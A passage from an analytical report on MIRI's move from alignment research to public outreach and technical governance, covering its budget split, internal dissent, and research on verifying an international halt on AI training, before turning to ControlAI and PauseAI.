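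Duleba also said her team would not organise protests or other grassroots campaigns, because these didn't play to its strengths and other groups were making progress with them, though some staff attended protests in their own time. The team would not build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities either. Others were already doing so, and she thought nobody could demonstrate the abilities that worried MIRI most until it was too late. The team also wanted to rely less on Yudkowsky, whose time and energy were already a bottleneck, and by the time of the tour for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* Soares was doing most of the interviews. A PauseAI member in the comments described a sensible division of labour in which MIRI sought the public's passive support, PauseAI sought its active support, and ControlAI lobbied.

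### The dissent in the footnotes

Bourgon's update announced the decision and included a long footnote disagreeing with it. The footnote is headed "Lisa comments", and its author is almost certainly Lisa Thiergart. Bourgon thanks her by her full name, and Stewart says she managed MIRI's research programme. Thiergart later wrote the study of verification methods with Aaron Scher.

Thiergart agreed that communications and policy could help in the short term, but she thought MIRI's longer-term advantage over others was in research. She wanted MIRI to keep a substantial focus on research and hire more people for experimental work. Unlike MIRI's old programme, this research would support regulation, for instance by working out how regulators could use measurements to set safety standards. She considered that work a priority for the next year or two.

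Thiergart also disagreed with MIRI about whom to persuade and how. MIRI planned to address the public with largely philosophical arguments. She thought there was a more serious lack of technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments, aimed at government science advisers, regulators and decision makers in AI companies. She thought influencing those companies and building an academic consensus was more promising than hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

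No major power has agreed to a halt since then, which fits her caution about quick results, but MIRI hadn't predicted one in that time. The weakness in her position, given her colleagues' beliefs, is that it relies on AI companies. If alignment is as hard as Yudkowsky thinks, a company that takes safety more seriously still can't build superintelligence safely, and a company that stops alone will be overtaken by its competitors.

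MIRI did much of what she asked for. In early 2024 it launched the Technical Governance Team, with Thiergart and Peter Barnett as its first members, to study the limits of the companies' own safety policies, answer requests for comment from standards bodies and governments, and advise policymakers. In January, MIRI had ranked all research below policy and communications. When Duleba restated the priorities in May, she listed technical governance research alongside those two, ahead of alignment research.

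### Doubts about influence and morale

Several readers doubted that MIRI would get anywhere with governments. One, citing environmental regulation, argued that policymakers have a poor record of listening to technical people and act only when it suits them or when popular support is very large. This reader suggested military analysts instead, because governments had sometimes heeded their warnings about nuclear weapons. Another worried that nobody important would read MIRI's material, even if it was excellent, because national security officials mostly read what bears directly on their work or comes from someone they respect.

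Duleba agreed that MIRI could fail in these ways. She said her team was recruiting test readers from the right audiences and would mostly rely on others to deliver the material, but she preferred not to give more detail. When asked how MIRI would judge its success, she said the only concrete measure that really mattered was whether humanity survived. For the year ahead, she hoped that the new website's readership would grow, that the team would become able to write without depending on a few key people, and that allies would report that the material had been useful in policy conversations. These results would not show whether any government had moved closer to a halt.

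One reader complained that MIRI had demoralised young people who might otherwise have solved alignment. Another, who had also found the change demoralising, replied that an organisation should do what it thinks works and not pretend to believe in something else to keep others trying. That seems right about honesty, but the discouragement may still have done damage. If MIRI is wrong about how hard alignment is, the people it put off are a real loss.

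A longstanding critic, who had argued in 2011 that MIRI was overconfident about solving alignment quickly, now thought it was overconfident about the difficulty. He still favoured something like a pause, because he put the chance of catastrophe from failed alignment at about half, and he feared that mistakes in MIRI's public campaign would discredit everyone else who wanted one. A similar worry was that visible progress on alignment, real or not, would cost MIRI its credibility. The MIRI respondent accepted the risk. He said that people ought to trust MIRI less on other subjects too if alignment proved easier than it claimed, and that he would be much less keen on government intervention if he expected a solution in time.

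### Will before verification

In 2024, MIRI's leaders wrote a great deal about making governments want a halt but very little about how to verify one. Duleba's "if and only if" implies that enforcement will follow once politicians understand the danger. One reader objected that a cap on the largest training runs would barely slow the search for better algorithms, which depends mostly on small experiments, so even a full pause on record-size runs would less than double the time left. Scher and colleagues later proposed restricting research to solve this problem. Duleba, who was not speaking for Soares or Yudkowsky, replied that the objection showed how important it was for powerful people to understand the problem, since they could then adapt the rules. She called the policy proposals "an incredible longshot" and said that MIRI mostly expected everyone to die.

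MIRI's change of mind in 2023 is better evidence than any of these statements. Bourgon cited a friendlier public, not a new way of inspecting data centres or counting chips, and MIRI became more hopeful about an international agreement as public opinion shifted. If its leaders had thought that a halt would collapse for lack of verification, an article in *TIME* would hardly have made them more hopeful. So they must have thought that checking a halt was at least possible, and that governments' unwillingness was a large part of what stood in the way. They need not have thought that checking would be easy. If the chance of a successful halt depends on governments' willingness multiplied by their ability to verify it, more willingness helps whenever verification is at all possible.

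MIRI chose blunt public communication partly because it thought other groups were too diplomatic, and it left protests to people who were better at them. These judgements were about where one small organisation would add most, not which condition was scarcer, and MIRI might have made them even if it had considered verification the harder problem. By then it was also funding some verification work. When a reader asked how verification would work under the international regime MIRI wanted, Duleba passed the question to Thiergart's team.

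## How does MIRI divide its money and staff?

For 2026, MIRI planned to spend about $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research. But it planned to spend almost the same amount on salaries for each, and some of the people it counts as researchers spend part of their time trying to persuade officials.

### What MIRI spends

Most of these figures come from MIRI's December 2025 appeal (MIRI, 2025). The 2024 projection is from MIRI (2024), published a year earlier.

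| Year | Spending | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2024 | $5.4M to $7.7M a year | Lowest in 2022, highest in 2020 |
| 2024 | $5.6M | Projection late in the year |
| 2025 | About $7.1M | Estimate late in the year |
| 2026 | About $8M | Median projection; the upper end is above $10M |

MIRI has mostly replaced its alignment research with outreach and governance research. Its 2026 budget is slightly above what it spent in 2020, when its team was largest, but lower after inflation. It seems to have paid for the change largely with money it raised in 2020 and 2021, when it was still an alignment organisation. Its reserves were about $16 million at the end of 2024, and it expected them to fall to $10 million by the end of 2025 if it received no more donations.

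MIRI split its median projection for 2026 as follows. Rounding means that not all the rows add up exactly.

| | Staff | Other costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outreach | $2.0M | $1.2M | $3.2M |
| Research | $2.1M | $0.2M | $2.3M |
| Operations | $1.3M | $1.2M | $2.6M |

Outreach gets 58% of MIRI's money outside operations but only 49% of the staff costs. Its larger share of the money comes entirely from programme costs, which are spending on projects beyond salaries. MIRI called the breakdown oversimplified and said it had left out many caveats.

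Outreach projects can be expensive. In 2025 the communications team organised its work around launching *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and MIRI said that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than it brought in. Research projects tend to be cheaper. The Technical Governance Team's research programme offered fellows $1,200 a week for eight weeks (Brewer and Barnett, 2025, *Announcing*). Stipends for ten fellows would total $96,000, slightly less than one month of the outreach programme budget.

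So the salaries are probably a better guide than the totals to how MIRI divides its effort. MIRI still chose how to use the extra million, since it could have hired perhaps five more researchers with it, if it could have found five it wanted.

### The two teams

At the start of 2024 the communications team consisted of Gretta Duleba and Rob Bensinger, who had done most of this work alone since 2014. Three more people joined by the end of April, according to Howe's *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*. Late in the year Duleba moved to working with Yudkowsky, and Duncan Sabien, who was already at MIRI, took over some of her duties, which left the team at five. A year later MIRI counted roughly seven, including Yudkowsky and Soares, who were not in the earlier count. Without them, the team grew from two to about five, probably almost entirely in 2024.

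The 2025 appeal gives no headcount for the Technical Governance Team. The team started in 2024 with two members, and MIRI announced in its *September 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that Aaron Scher and Joe Collman had joined. Four members of the team co-wrote the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, so it had at least four people in 2025. The budget suggests a few more. At an average cost of $200,000 each, which is a guess, $2.1 million would pay for about ten people, including some alignment researchers and some people MIRI hadn't hired yet. A fair estimate for the end of 2025 is between four and eight, close to the size of the communications team.

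A bigger budget would probably not have bought MIRI much more persuasion in 2024, because money wasn't the only limit on its communications. Howe wrote that in 2023 journalists wanted more interviews than MIRI's spokespeople could give, and that good spokespeople are especially hard to find. Demand fell somewhat in 2024. Senior staff and the new writers also disagreed about which arguments would work on which audiences, which Duleba thought was a major obstacle to publishing anything. Some of the team were disappointed by how little they put out that year.

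### Research that is partly persuasion

The Technical Governance Team says on its website that it writes technical reports and engages with policymakers. According to MIRI, the team does not focus on public education, advocacy or alignment research. This fairly describes how it differs from the communications team, but overstates the separation between research and persuasion.

In August 2026 MIRI was advertising for a policy adviser, preferably in Washington, to join the Technical Governance Team on a salary of $100,000 to $300,000. Although the team may not focus on advocacy, the adviser would mainly deal with policymakers and collaborators, for instance by briefing government offices, commenting on draft legislation and turning policy ideas into bills. MIRI particularly wanted people with a background in government or a record of advocating for policy changes.

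MIRI budgets most governance work as research, so it probably counts the adviser's post as research too. Legal limits on lobbying don't explain why MIRI would want only one adviser. If MIRI has chosen the IRS's size-based test, its lobbying allowance would cover at least one adviser's salary even if everything the adviser did counted as lobbying.

Governance and communications staff also do some of each other's work. In the second half of 2024 the governance researchers began asking communications writers to help them finish papers, and by the end of 2025 MIRI was describing this as a normal part of a staff writer's job. Joe Rogero, one of the writers, compiled a memo on signs that China might cooperate on governing AI. Scher, who studies verification, wrote a statement on the danger of superintelligence that Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed on MIRI's behalf.

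These overlaps could change the split considerably. If a quarter of research salaries actually paid for persuading officials, persuasion would get about 68% of the money outside operations. If a fifth of outreach salaries paid for work on governance papers, persuasion would get about 51%. Both fractions are invented, but they give an idea of how uncertain the 58% is.

Much of the research isn't about verification either. The Technical Governance Team also works on domestic regulation, forecasting and the weaknesses of companies' safety plans, and MIRI still supports a small amount of alignment research. MIRI doesn't publish how much of its research budget goes to verification, so the $2.3 million is better read as a rough upper limit than as an estimate. If the share were a third, it would be about $0.8 million, or 14% of the money outside operations.

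### Who paid for the new strategy

In 2024 MIRI said it didn't know how many of the people who had funded its alignment research would also fund communications and policy. If few did, it would have to change its plans drastically. Its December 2025 fundraiser, the first in six years, was partly a way to find out.

MIRI hoped to raise $6 million and raised $3.4 million. About $1.8 million came from individual donors, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund matched the first $1.6 million. MIRI estimates that 155 returning donors gave 62% of the individual donations, or about $1.1 million, and 195 new donors gave the rest. So a fair number of old supporters accepted the change, but individual donors together gave less than a quarter of a year's budget.

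Two large gifts early in 2026 mattered much more. An anonymous donor gave $2.9 million to meet the fundraiser's target, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million, more than MIRI has spent in any year since 2019. The money raised and the $10 million that MIRI expected to have left total about $26 million, enough for two and a half years at the upper end of its projected spending. MIRI mentioned no conditions on either gift in its announcement.

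The timing of MIRI's funding makes it less likely that donors decided the split. Until the end of 2025 MIRI was mainly spending money it already had, and most of the new money came from two people after it had published its plans. Moskovitz may well have liked the book, but he donated after MIRI had written it.

### Where new money has gone

MIRI started recruiting for communications before it knew about the large gifts. In *MIRI Comms is hiring*, MIRI (2025) said it hoped to hire two to eight people within three months, most of them on salaries of $80,000 to $160,000. The roles included a social media manager, a media outreach director and an analyst to track which messages worked. It also invited applications from national media figures who were worth $500,000 a year. MIRI's 2026 projection had allowed $0.6 million to $1 million for new staff across the whole organisation. Eight communications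 hires at $120,000 each would cost $960,000, nearly all of the upper figure.

MIRI also recruited for its governance work. A main goal of the 2026 fellowship was to find full-time staff for the Technical Governance Team. MIRI was also advertising for governance researchers in June, two months before it advertised for the policy adviser. It may not have filled these positions. In its June 2026 newsletter, MIRI described new projects and papers but didn't announce any new staff.

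MIRI's most visible new project is AI StopWatch, a news service that part of the communications team launched in May 2026 after a month of private testing. Howe writes in *Against the AI Framing Multiverse* that the service usually publishes two to five posts a day, including weekends, along with a daily email and a podcast of 10 to 20 minutes. He wanted a site he could recommend to his mother, his congressional representative and journalists who don't follow AI closely.

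Howe started it because he thought news coverage described AI in too many incompatible ways for an outsider to follow. He and his colleagues had collected about 3,400 articles, videos and other items over six months, and he used Anthropic's model Claude to label the assumptions in each. When someone threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Sam Altman's home in April, for example, coverage that treated AI as a threat to human survival rose briefly, and then a larger wave of coverage dismissed such fears as scaremongering or marketing. Howe admits that his methods are crude.

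StopWatch also covers jobs, robots and privacy. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) explains that people who don't worry about extinction may be more willing to hear MIRI's views on it if they already read its writers on other subjects. Publishing on StopWatch's schedule probably takes at least two people full-time, which is a lot for a team of seven.

StopWatch also departs from MIRI's plan. At the end of 2025, MIRI expected to produce less new material in 2026 and to help other people use what it already had, though it also planned to respond more to the news. A few months later it was publishing every day. MIRI probably would not have changed course if it thought it had already said enough to the public.

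The governance team also published six papers for a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning, a leading AI conference. But of the six newest posts on MIRI's website in late November 2026, only the one about those papers dealt mainly with technical research. The others included posts about the StopWatch launch and the e-book giveaway, and one headed "Meeting the moment", about the public debate that followed a resignation at Anthropic and calls for a slowdown.

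### What the split suggests about MIRI's beliefs

The simple W × V model assumes that each 1% increase in spending on political will or verification raises it by a fixed percentage. If that holds, a 58% share for outreach implies that MIRI thinks this percentage is about 1.4 times as large for political will as for verification. The share doesn't show which of the two is scarcer.

If each doubling of either budget instead adds the same number of percentage points, spending 58% on persuasion implies that a halt is only about 1.4 times as likely to be verifiable as to be wanted. MIRI probably doesn't believe this, since its communications manager called its policy proposals an incredible longshot. It seems to think the gap is much larger, which would justify spending far more than 58% on persuasion unless governance research also helps win over governments. MIRI does seem to think it helps,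 since it wants to give politicians its research as proposals they can act on.

An even simpler explanation is that MIRI never chose a ratio. A MIRI employee, commenting on the 2025 fundraiser in a personal capacity, said that MIRI doesn't usually have a fixed sum to divide between projects. It funds a central administration, considers whether each idea is worth doing, and then looks for the money, sometimes from allies willing to pay for that project. In his experience, a project has a chance only if someone with a clear and ambitious vision owns it. If he is right, the 58% is mostly a result of who proposed which projects. A critic in the same discussion wanted to know how MIRI had allocated its budget to past projects, and this answer would not have satisfied a donor who wanted to compare charities.

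With $26 million in reserve, MIRI can afford both a newsletter editor and a chip researcher, but it has to ration its leaders' time, which donations can't increase. Soares and Yudkowsky belong to the communications team. In the spring of 2026 Soares took part in a public debate hosted by the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, spoke at Harvard and at a CNBC event for chief executives, and gave at least two long interviews. Bourgon, who is responsible for both teams as chief executive, spoke at Yale and on Fox News, and does much of MIRI's work with policymakers. Soares and Yudkowsky have also done some governance work, helping to write the draft treaty that MIRI published with the book.

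MIRI has put Soares and Yudkowsky on its persuasion team, though both spent most of their careers on technical research. They may be better at interviews than at designing inspections, but their assignment is still stronger evidence than the budget that MIRI thinks political will is scarcer than verification methods.

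## What has MIRI's verification research found?

MIRI's researchers think governments could check most of a halt with inspectors, intelligence agencies and existing technology. In 2026 they made progress on the harder task of checking what a rival's data centre is doing without learning its secrets, though much of the equipment exists only as designs. They have fewer solutions for small secret sites, a problem they expect to grow each year.

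### Locating chips and testing models

In their 2024 study, Scher and Thiergart considered how countries could locate each other's AI chips, make sure that nobody uses them for large training runs, and confirm the results of tests on finished models. MIRI's March 2026 summary of the study describes both inspections and a way to locate chips remotely. Each chip would regularly exchange messages with several servers, and the delays would show roughly where on Earth it was. Governments would then not need to let inspectors in permanently. But each chip would prove its identity with a secret key stored inside it, and a well-funded state could extract the key and use it to fake the chip's location. Remote tracking therefore has to wait for chips that are harder to tamper with.

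Ruling out large training runs would be easier if some chips could run finished models but not train new ones. Companies such as Groq now sell chips that specialise in running models. MIRI thinks these chips would probably be inefficient for training, but a determined state might use them anyway, so manufacturers would have to design chips specifically to prevent training.

Countries might also want to test each other's models for dangerous abilities, but the owner could cheat by submitting a weaker model than the one it uses. One defence is to run the test in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that can prove which program it is running, though existing chips may not be secure enough to withstand a hostile government. Even a secure test might miss dangerous abilities, because AI's abilities are growing faster than researchers' skill at measuring them. This probably helps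 to explain why MIRI's later proposals focus on how much computing goes into a model, which is easier to measure than what the model can do.

In their May 2025 agenda, Barnett and Scher tied this work to the off switch. In the scenario they call "Off Switch and Halt", the world builds the switch first and may later use it for a global moratorium.

### The draft agreement

In November 2025 Scher and colleagues published a full draft of an agreement. Its central limits cap the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that developers use to train a model. The last column below shows how long each kind of run would take on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, working non-stop at full speed.

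| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Up to a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors must approve it and may monitor it | A week to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | More than two years |
| Additional training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned | More than ten weeks |

Companies already train models above the upper limit. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using both, because the ban applies only to new training. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous, and because better methods keep getting more out of a run of the same size. They point out that arms agreements have set limits below existing levels before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the naval powers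 to scrap dozens of large warships.

A developer planning a run in the middle range would have to submit its code and data in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing and check that it used only techniques on an approved list. Officials could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. They could also exempt projects they considered safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

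Developers could evade these limits by training models on chips that nobody knew about, so the draft bans anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, so the rule also covers other chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which few private individuals would spend. Chips in different buildings count as one cluster if fast connections link them or if they work on the same task. To find existing chips, governments would use sales records, electricity consumption, compulsory reporting, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections.

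The chip limit and the training limits depend on each other. A banned run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take two years on the largest cluster allowed without registration, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed. But if the number of operations needed keeps falling threefold each year, the same result would take only about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP four years later, or nine days on the same cluster.

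Scher and colleagues would restrict research to slow this trend and reduce the risk of sudden advances. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' progress at once. Someone might also find a completely different way to build AI that needs few chips, which would make counting chips ineffective. The draft agreement would ban research that moves towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. They say they are not excited about restricting research and want the ban to be as narrow as possible.

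An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body under a director-general would run the inspections and propose changes to the rules. In an emergency the director-general could tighten a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Washington and Beijing would probably not join without a veto, but a veto would let either of them block the lower limits the agreement would need to keep working as training methods improve.

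Inspections can't prevent open breaches, so the draft relies on export controls, diplomatic pressure and sanctions to deal with them, and finally on unspecified means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. It treats any unauthorised development beyond the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so other countries wouldn't have to prove intent. Scher and colleagues considered the objection that a country with thousands of working chips could break the agreement and make progress before anyone intervened. If governments scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues would keep the chips so that people could continue using existing AI. This makes the agreement easier to accept but leaves less time to respond to a breach, so governments must be willing to act quickly.

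### Checking what chips are doing

Inspectors would need to distinguish a data centre that trains new models from one that only runs existing ones. They would have to do this without seeing the owner's models or customer data, or the owner's government would never agree. Three of MIRI's six workshop papers from 2026 address this problem.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to identify training from measurements that Nvidia chips already report, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. These measurements include nothing from the model or its data. Training should still affect them, because it adds a backward calculation that is used to adjust the model's weights and takes about twice as many operations as running the model forwards.

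Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs of 162 tasks on nine types of chip, and used the readings to teach a program to separate training from everything else. It classified 98.2% of runs correctly, catching 98.9% of the training runs but also flagging 3.1% of the others. At that rate, 100,000 non-training jobs would produce about 3,000 false alarms, so inspectors would need a second check before accusing anyone. They could set the program to flag fewer runs, but it would then miss more training.

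The researchers then spent five rounds trying to fool their own program and devised 20 kinds of disguise. Against kinds it had never seen, the program was right 95% of the time on average, or 92% if the average included evaders who had studied the program. Its accuracy was below 90% for five of the 20 kinds, and against the hardest tasks it ranged from 43% to 87%. A cheat would choose the disguise that worked best, so the lowest figures matter more than the average. The difficult cases all involved a single chip. The program caught at least 99.6% of the training that used several chips at once, as a large forbidden run would have to. But the experiments used at most eight chips, and a frontier run uses thousands.

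The method also depends on genuine readings. A government that owns the data centre controls the software, so it could switch the readings off or replace them with false ones. Rahman and Tajdari assume that hardware on the chip would prevent this, but developers still have to make that hardware secure.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose another approach in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. A device on every connection between a data centre and the outside world would compute a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but doesn't reveal its contents. The other government would receive only the hashes. Later it could choose some at random and require the owner to feed the original data into a secure facility, where computers would check that the data matched the hashes and that the owner's declared work explained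 it.

Inspectors wouldn't need many samples. If a fraction p of the records is false and they check k of them at random, the chance that they catch at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks give them a 96% chance, however many records there are.

Neither government would have to trust the other's electronics. A glass splitter in the optical fibre would give the owner a copy of everything the device sent out, so the owner could confirm that it contained only correct hashes. The device would also scrub the parts of the traffic where an owner might hide messages. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, plus fairly cheap parts. They have published a design but have not yet shown that it works in a large data centre. Even a perfect device would only stop an owner from smuggling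 the results of secret work out through the cables. The owner could still do the work, and guards would have to make sure the building had no hidden transmitters.

Tapping closer to the chips would reveal more, but Baker, Kulp and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), think tapping the connections of individual chips would be very difficult. Taps on whole servers would be easier to install but would reveal less. Cankaya and colleagues chose the edge of the data centre partly because they want a method governments can add to sites with 100,000 chips or more.

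Inspectors can check the declared work by repeating it, but only if the same work always gives the same answer. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the result. To three significant figures, 100 + 0.4 is 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But 0.4 + 0.4 is 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. AI chips add billions of numbers in an order that depends on the model of chip, the software and how many requests the chip is handling at once. Auditors have therefore had to accept answers that nearly match, and an owner could hide information in the small differences.

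*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that most of these differences are predictable. When Cankaya repeated a calculation on the same type of chip with the same software and the same number of requests, the results matched to the last digit. Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and exactly reproduces the results of four types of Nvidia chip, so inspectors wouldn't need to own the same chips. Data centre owners would also have to record how many requests the chip was handling at each step. Some compressed models are an exception, because one software routine adds their numbers in whatever order they arrive. Switching to another routine solved the problem for the model Cankaya tested.

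This seems the most convincing of the three results, because an exact match leaves nothing to argue about. But it covers only running models, and inspectors would also want to check training. The full test of the emulator used a fairly small model, Qwen 3 4B.

### What to build first

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) combines the taps and the repeated calculations into one system. The paper is a working draft, which Cankaya published partly so that experts in security and diplomacy would point out its mistakes.

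Cankaya thinks researchers should aim for a monitoring system that governments can add to existing data centres within weeks or months, using parts they can already buy. It should cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. It should record each piece of work separately, because it is hard to tell from totals, such as the amount of computing used for training, whether an owner is breaking more detailed rules. Both sides would also need guards, cameras and random inspections, since no seal or sensor can reliably keep a capable state from tampering with equipment that nobody is watching.

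Cankaya also advises researchers to give much lower priority to chips that two rival governments could both trust. Nuclear arms control researchers tried for three decades to build such shared electronics, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. A saboteur can alter a chip during manufacture in ways that even an electron microscope is unlikely to reveal. In Cankaya's design, each side would bring its own computer to the secure facility, both computers would run the same check, and the result would leave the building only if the two matched. This is a change of emphasis for MIRI, whose summary of the 2024 study had recommended early research on secure chips.

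The system can deter cheating without preventing every violation. Cankaya assumes that a cheating government wants to stay inside the agreement and avoid exposure, so it has to evade every check every time. Such a government won't cheat if the chance of exposure, multiplied by the harm exposure would do to it, is greater than what it expects to gain. But the inspectors might also find a mismatch caused by a software fault. If they treat every fault as cheating, the agreement will soon collapse, and if they accept faults as an excuse, cheats will use it. Cankaya suggests that the parties agree in advance on a series of steps for investigating mismatches, but leaves the details open because they are partly political.

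Some other methods are even less developed. In the summer of 2026 MIRI published projects by outside fellows and trainees on limiting the speed of connections between chips and on using trusted execution environments for monitoring. Both ideas come from the 2024 study and still need testing. Nobody has a dependable way to verify what data a developer used to train a model. Inspectors would need one if an agreement restricted improvements in data.

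### Sites that nobody has declared

All these methods apply only to data centres that inspectors know about. A reader of Cankaya's draft, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, objected online that the system fails if a government and its companies can build data centres in secret, so the two sides at least need a trustworthy way to track chips. Someone who appears to be Cankaya agreed and described the solutions as "more politics-shaped than they are technology-shaped". Governments have to agree to open their sites and share their records before engineers can do much.

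MIRI's researchers have also found that developers could train powerful models on hardware spread across many sites, each too small to trigger monitoring. MIRI suggests countering this with chip tracking, whistleblower programmes and limits on how much unregistered hardware anyone can hold.

Secret research needs even less hardware. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites an analysis finding that developers had worked out about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less than eight H100-equivalents. The draft agreement would let anyone keep twice that much hardware without registration, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of eight or so. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. A secret team would eventually need more chips to learn which of its ideas worked at scale,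 and it would then be easier to detect.

Scher lists 28 measures that could help verify a ban on research. Eight would help find secret projects, 12 would monitor organisations known to have the relevant skills, and five would check registered chips. The other three would stop dangerous models and methods from spreading, which isn't verification in the usual sense.

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective ways to find secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects because of their information, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. A halt agreement could offer similar rewards, as well as asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Inspectors could also demand to search suspicious sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets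 its members request a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which can't refuse. No member has ever used this right, so a legal power to inspect doesn't guarantee that governments will be willing to use it.

At known AI companies, software could read the code and the requests that people send to AI models, and pass only suspicious cases to human reviewers. Inspectors would also check training runs on registered chips for unfamiliar methods. A secret team might still make a discovery on a few hidden chips, but would struggle to use it on a large registered cluster without being detected.

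The draft agreement also relies on few people being able to do this research. Scher expects AI systems to be doing much or perhaps all of it by the time an agreement takes effect. A government that already had such a system could run a secret project with chips and very few people, which would leave fewer potential informers. But closely monitoring an AI system raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring a person.

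Scher guesses that a criminal ban would reduce frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. The paper reaches no firm conclusion on how easily countries could verify a ban. It also warns that governments could misuse some of the same measures to suppress legitimate research or political opponents.

### Would the agreement work, and for how long?

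Scher and colleagues believe that their agreement would be "technically sufficient" to hold off superintelligence if governments adopted it today, and that governments lack the political will to do so. This suggests that the obstacles are mostly political. But nobody can test the claim of technical sufficiency without a treaty. The claim is more plausible for large projects, which need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, than for small research teams, which Scher's later paper found no reliable way to locate.

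The claim also applies only to the moment when they made it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) considers how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later wanted to. AI chips could spread to so many places that nobody could find them all, better algorithms could make small clusters dangerous, or a company could release a catastrophically dangerous model, such as one able to automate AI research. Scher and colleagues point out that once such a model exists, limits on training are no longer enough, and governments would also have to control how people use AI, which would require much more intrusive checks.

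Progress in algorithms may already be faster than the draft agreement assumes. In December 2025 MIRI's governance team published a tentative estimate that the computing needed to match an existing model might fall by as much as 60 times a year, instead of three. If so, a developer could match a run of 10²⁴ FLOP one year later in about 12 days on 16 H100s. The agreement is meant to slow this progress by restricting research, but it couldn't undo progress made before governments signed, so they would have to start with lower limits and monitor more and smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues say that widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued. They doubt that governments could monitor those computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

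Barnett thinks people may not be able to tell when governments are about to lose this ability, so he wants governments to act early. They could track existing and new chips, pay for better verification technology, and set up ways for the United States and China to share information. He argues that this would cost relatively little and would let governments decide later whether to call a halt. His case is stronger for tracking new chips, which come from a few factories, than for finding chips already spread around the world.

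### Why pay for this if political will is scarcer?

Outside operations, MIRI spends more on outreach than on research, but it still funds all this work. Barnett's argument offers one reason. In the W × V model, V (the chance that a halt can be verified) may fall while campaigners are trying to raise W (the chance that governments want one). If the spread of chips and better algorithms cut V from 60% to 30%, W would have to double to keep the chance of a lasting halt the same. Verification research can therefore be worth funding even if it only stops V from falling.

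Better verification might also reduce the political will needed for a halt. Cankaya expects governments' willingness to negotiate a rule to depend largely on whether they can verify it. A government would probably find it easier to hand over hashes than to let a rival's inspectors read its companies' code. Cankaya and colleagues quote Vice President Vance as an example of the dispute over whether a country can safely restrain itself. Asked in an interview about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause as well. A convincing way to check what China was doing would remove that reason for doubt, though he may have others.

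MIRI's researchers are also preparing for the possibility that world leaders suddenly decide to act. Scher and colleagues want a draft agreement and a set of measures ready by then, and they propose that countries start with modest steps to build trust before the full agreement. Cankaya wants a system that governments could install within months, partly because new AI hardware takes years to arrive.

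These are good reasons to fund some verification research, but they don't show how much. Better taps would be useless if governments refused to let anyone install them. The largest gap in the system is finding every chip, which Cankaya considers a mostly political problem. Someone who accepts MIRI's findings might conclude that a small team of engineers is enough to work on data centres, and that additional money should go towards persuading governments to register their chips.

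## Why do ControlAI and PauseAI work mainly on persuasion?

ControlAI and PauseAI both think governments lack the political will for a halt, and neither does anything like MIRI's verification research. ControlAI thinks nobody has told most lawmakers that superintelligence could kill everyone, so it spends most of its effort on informing people. PauseAI thinks even lawmakers who believe this have little to gain by acting, because no group of voters will reward them, so it spends most of its effort on organising people.

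### The awareness gap

Introducing ControlAI's results for 2025, Miotti (2026) wrote that countries won't bear the real costs of preventing superintelligence unless their leaders and citizens understand the danger, and that hardly any do. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour call basic awareness the "primary bottleneck" to an international ban.

ControlAI and PauseAI largely blame experts for not telling lawmakers and the public about the risk of extinction. ControlAI's staff had met lawmakers more than 300 times, and most of those lawmakers had never heard anyone explain the risk or heard of the one-sentence statement on extinction that the heads of the leading AI companies signed in 2023. Politicians aren't much impressed by the statement, because they expect people who fear that everyone will die to do more than sign something once. According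 to Miotti and colleagues, many researchers at AI companies arrange their lives around the danger but don't talk about it in public.

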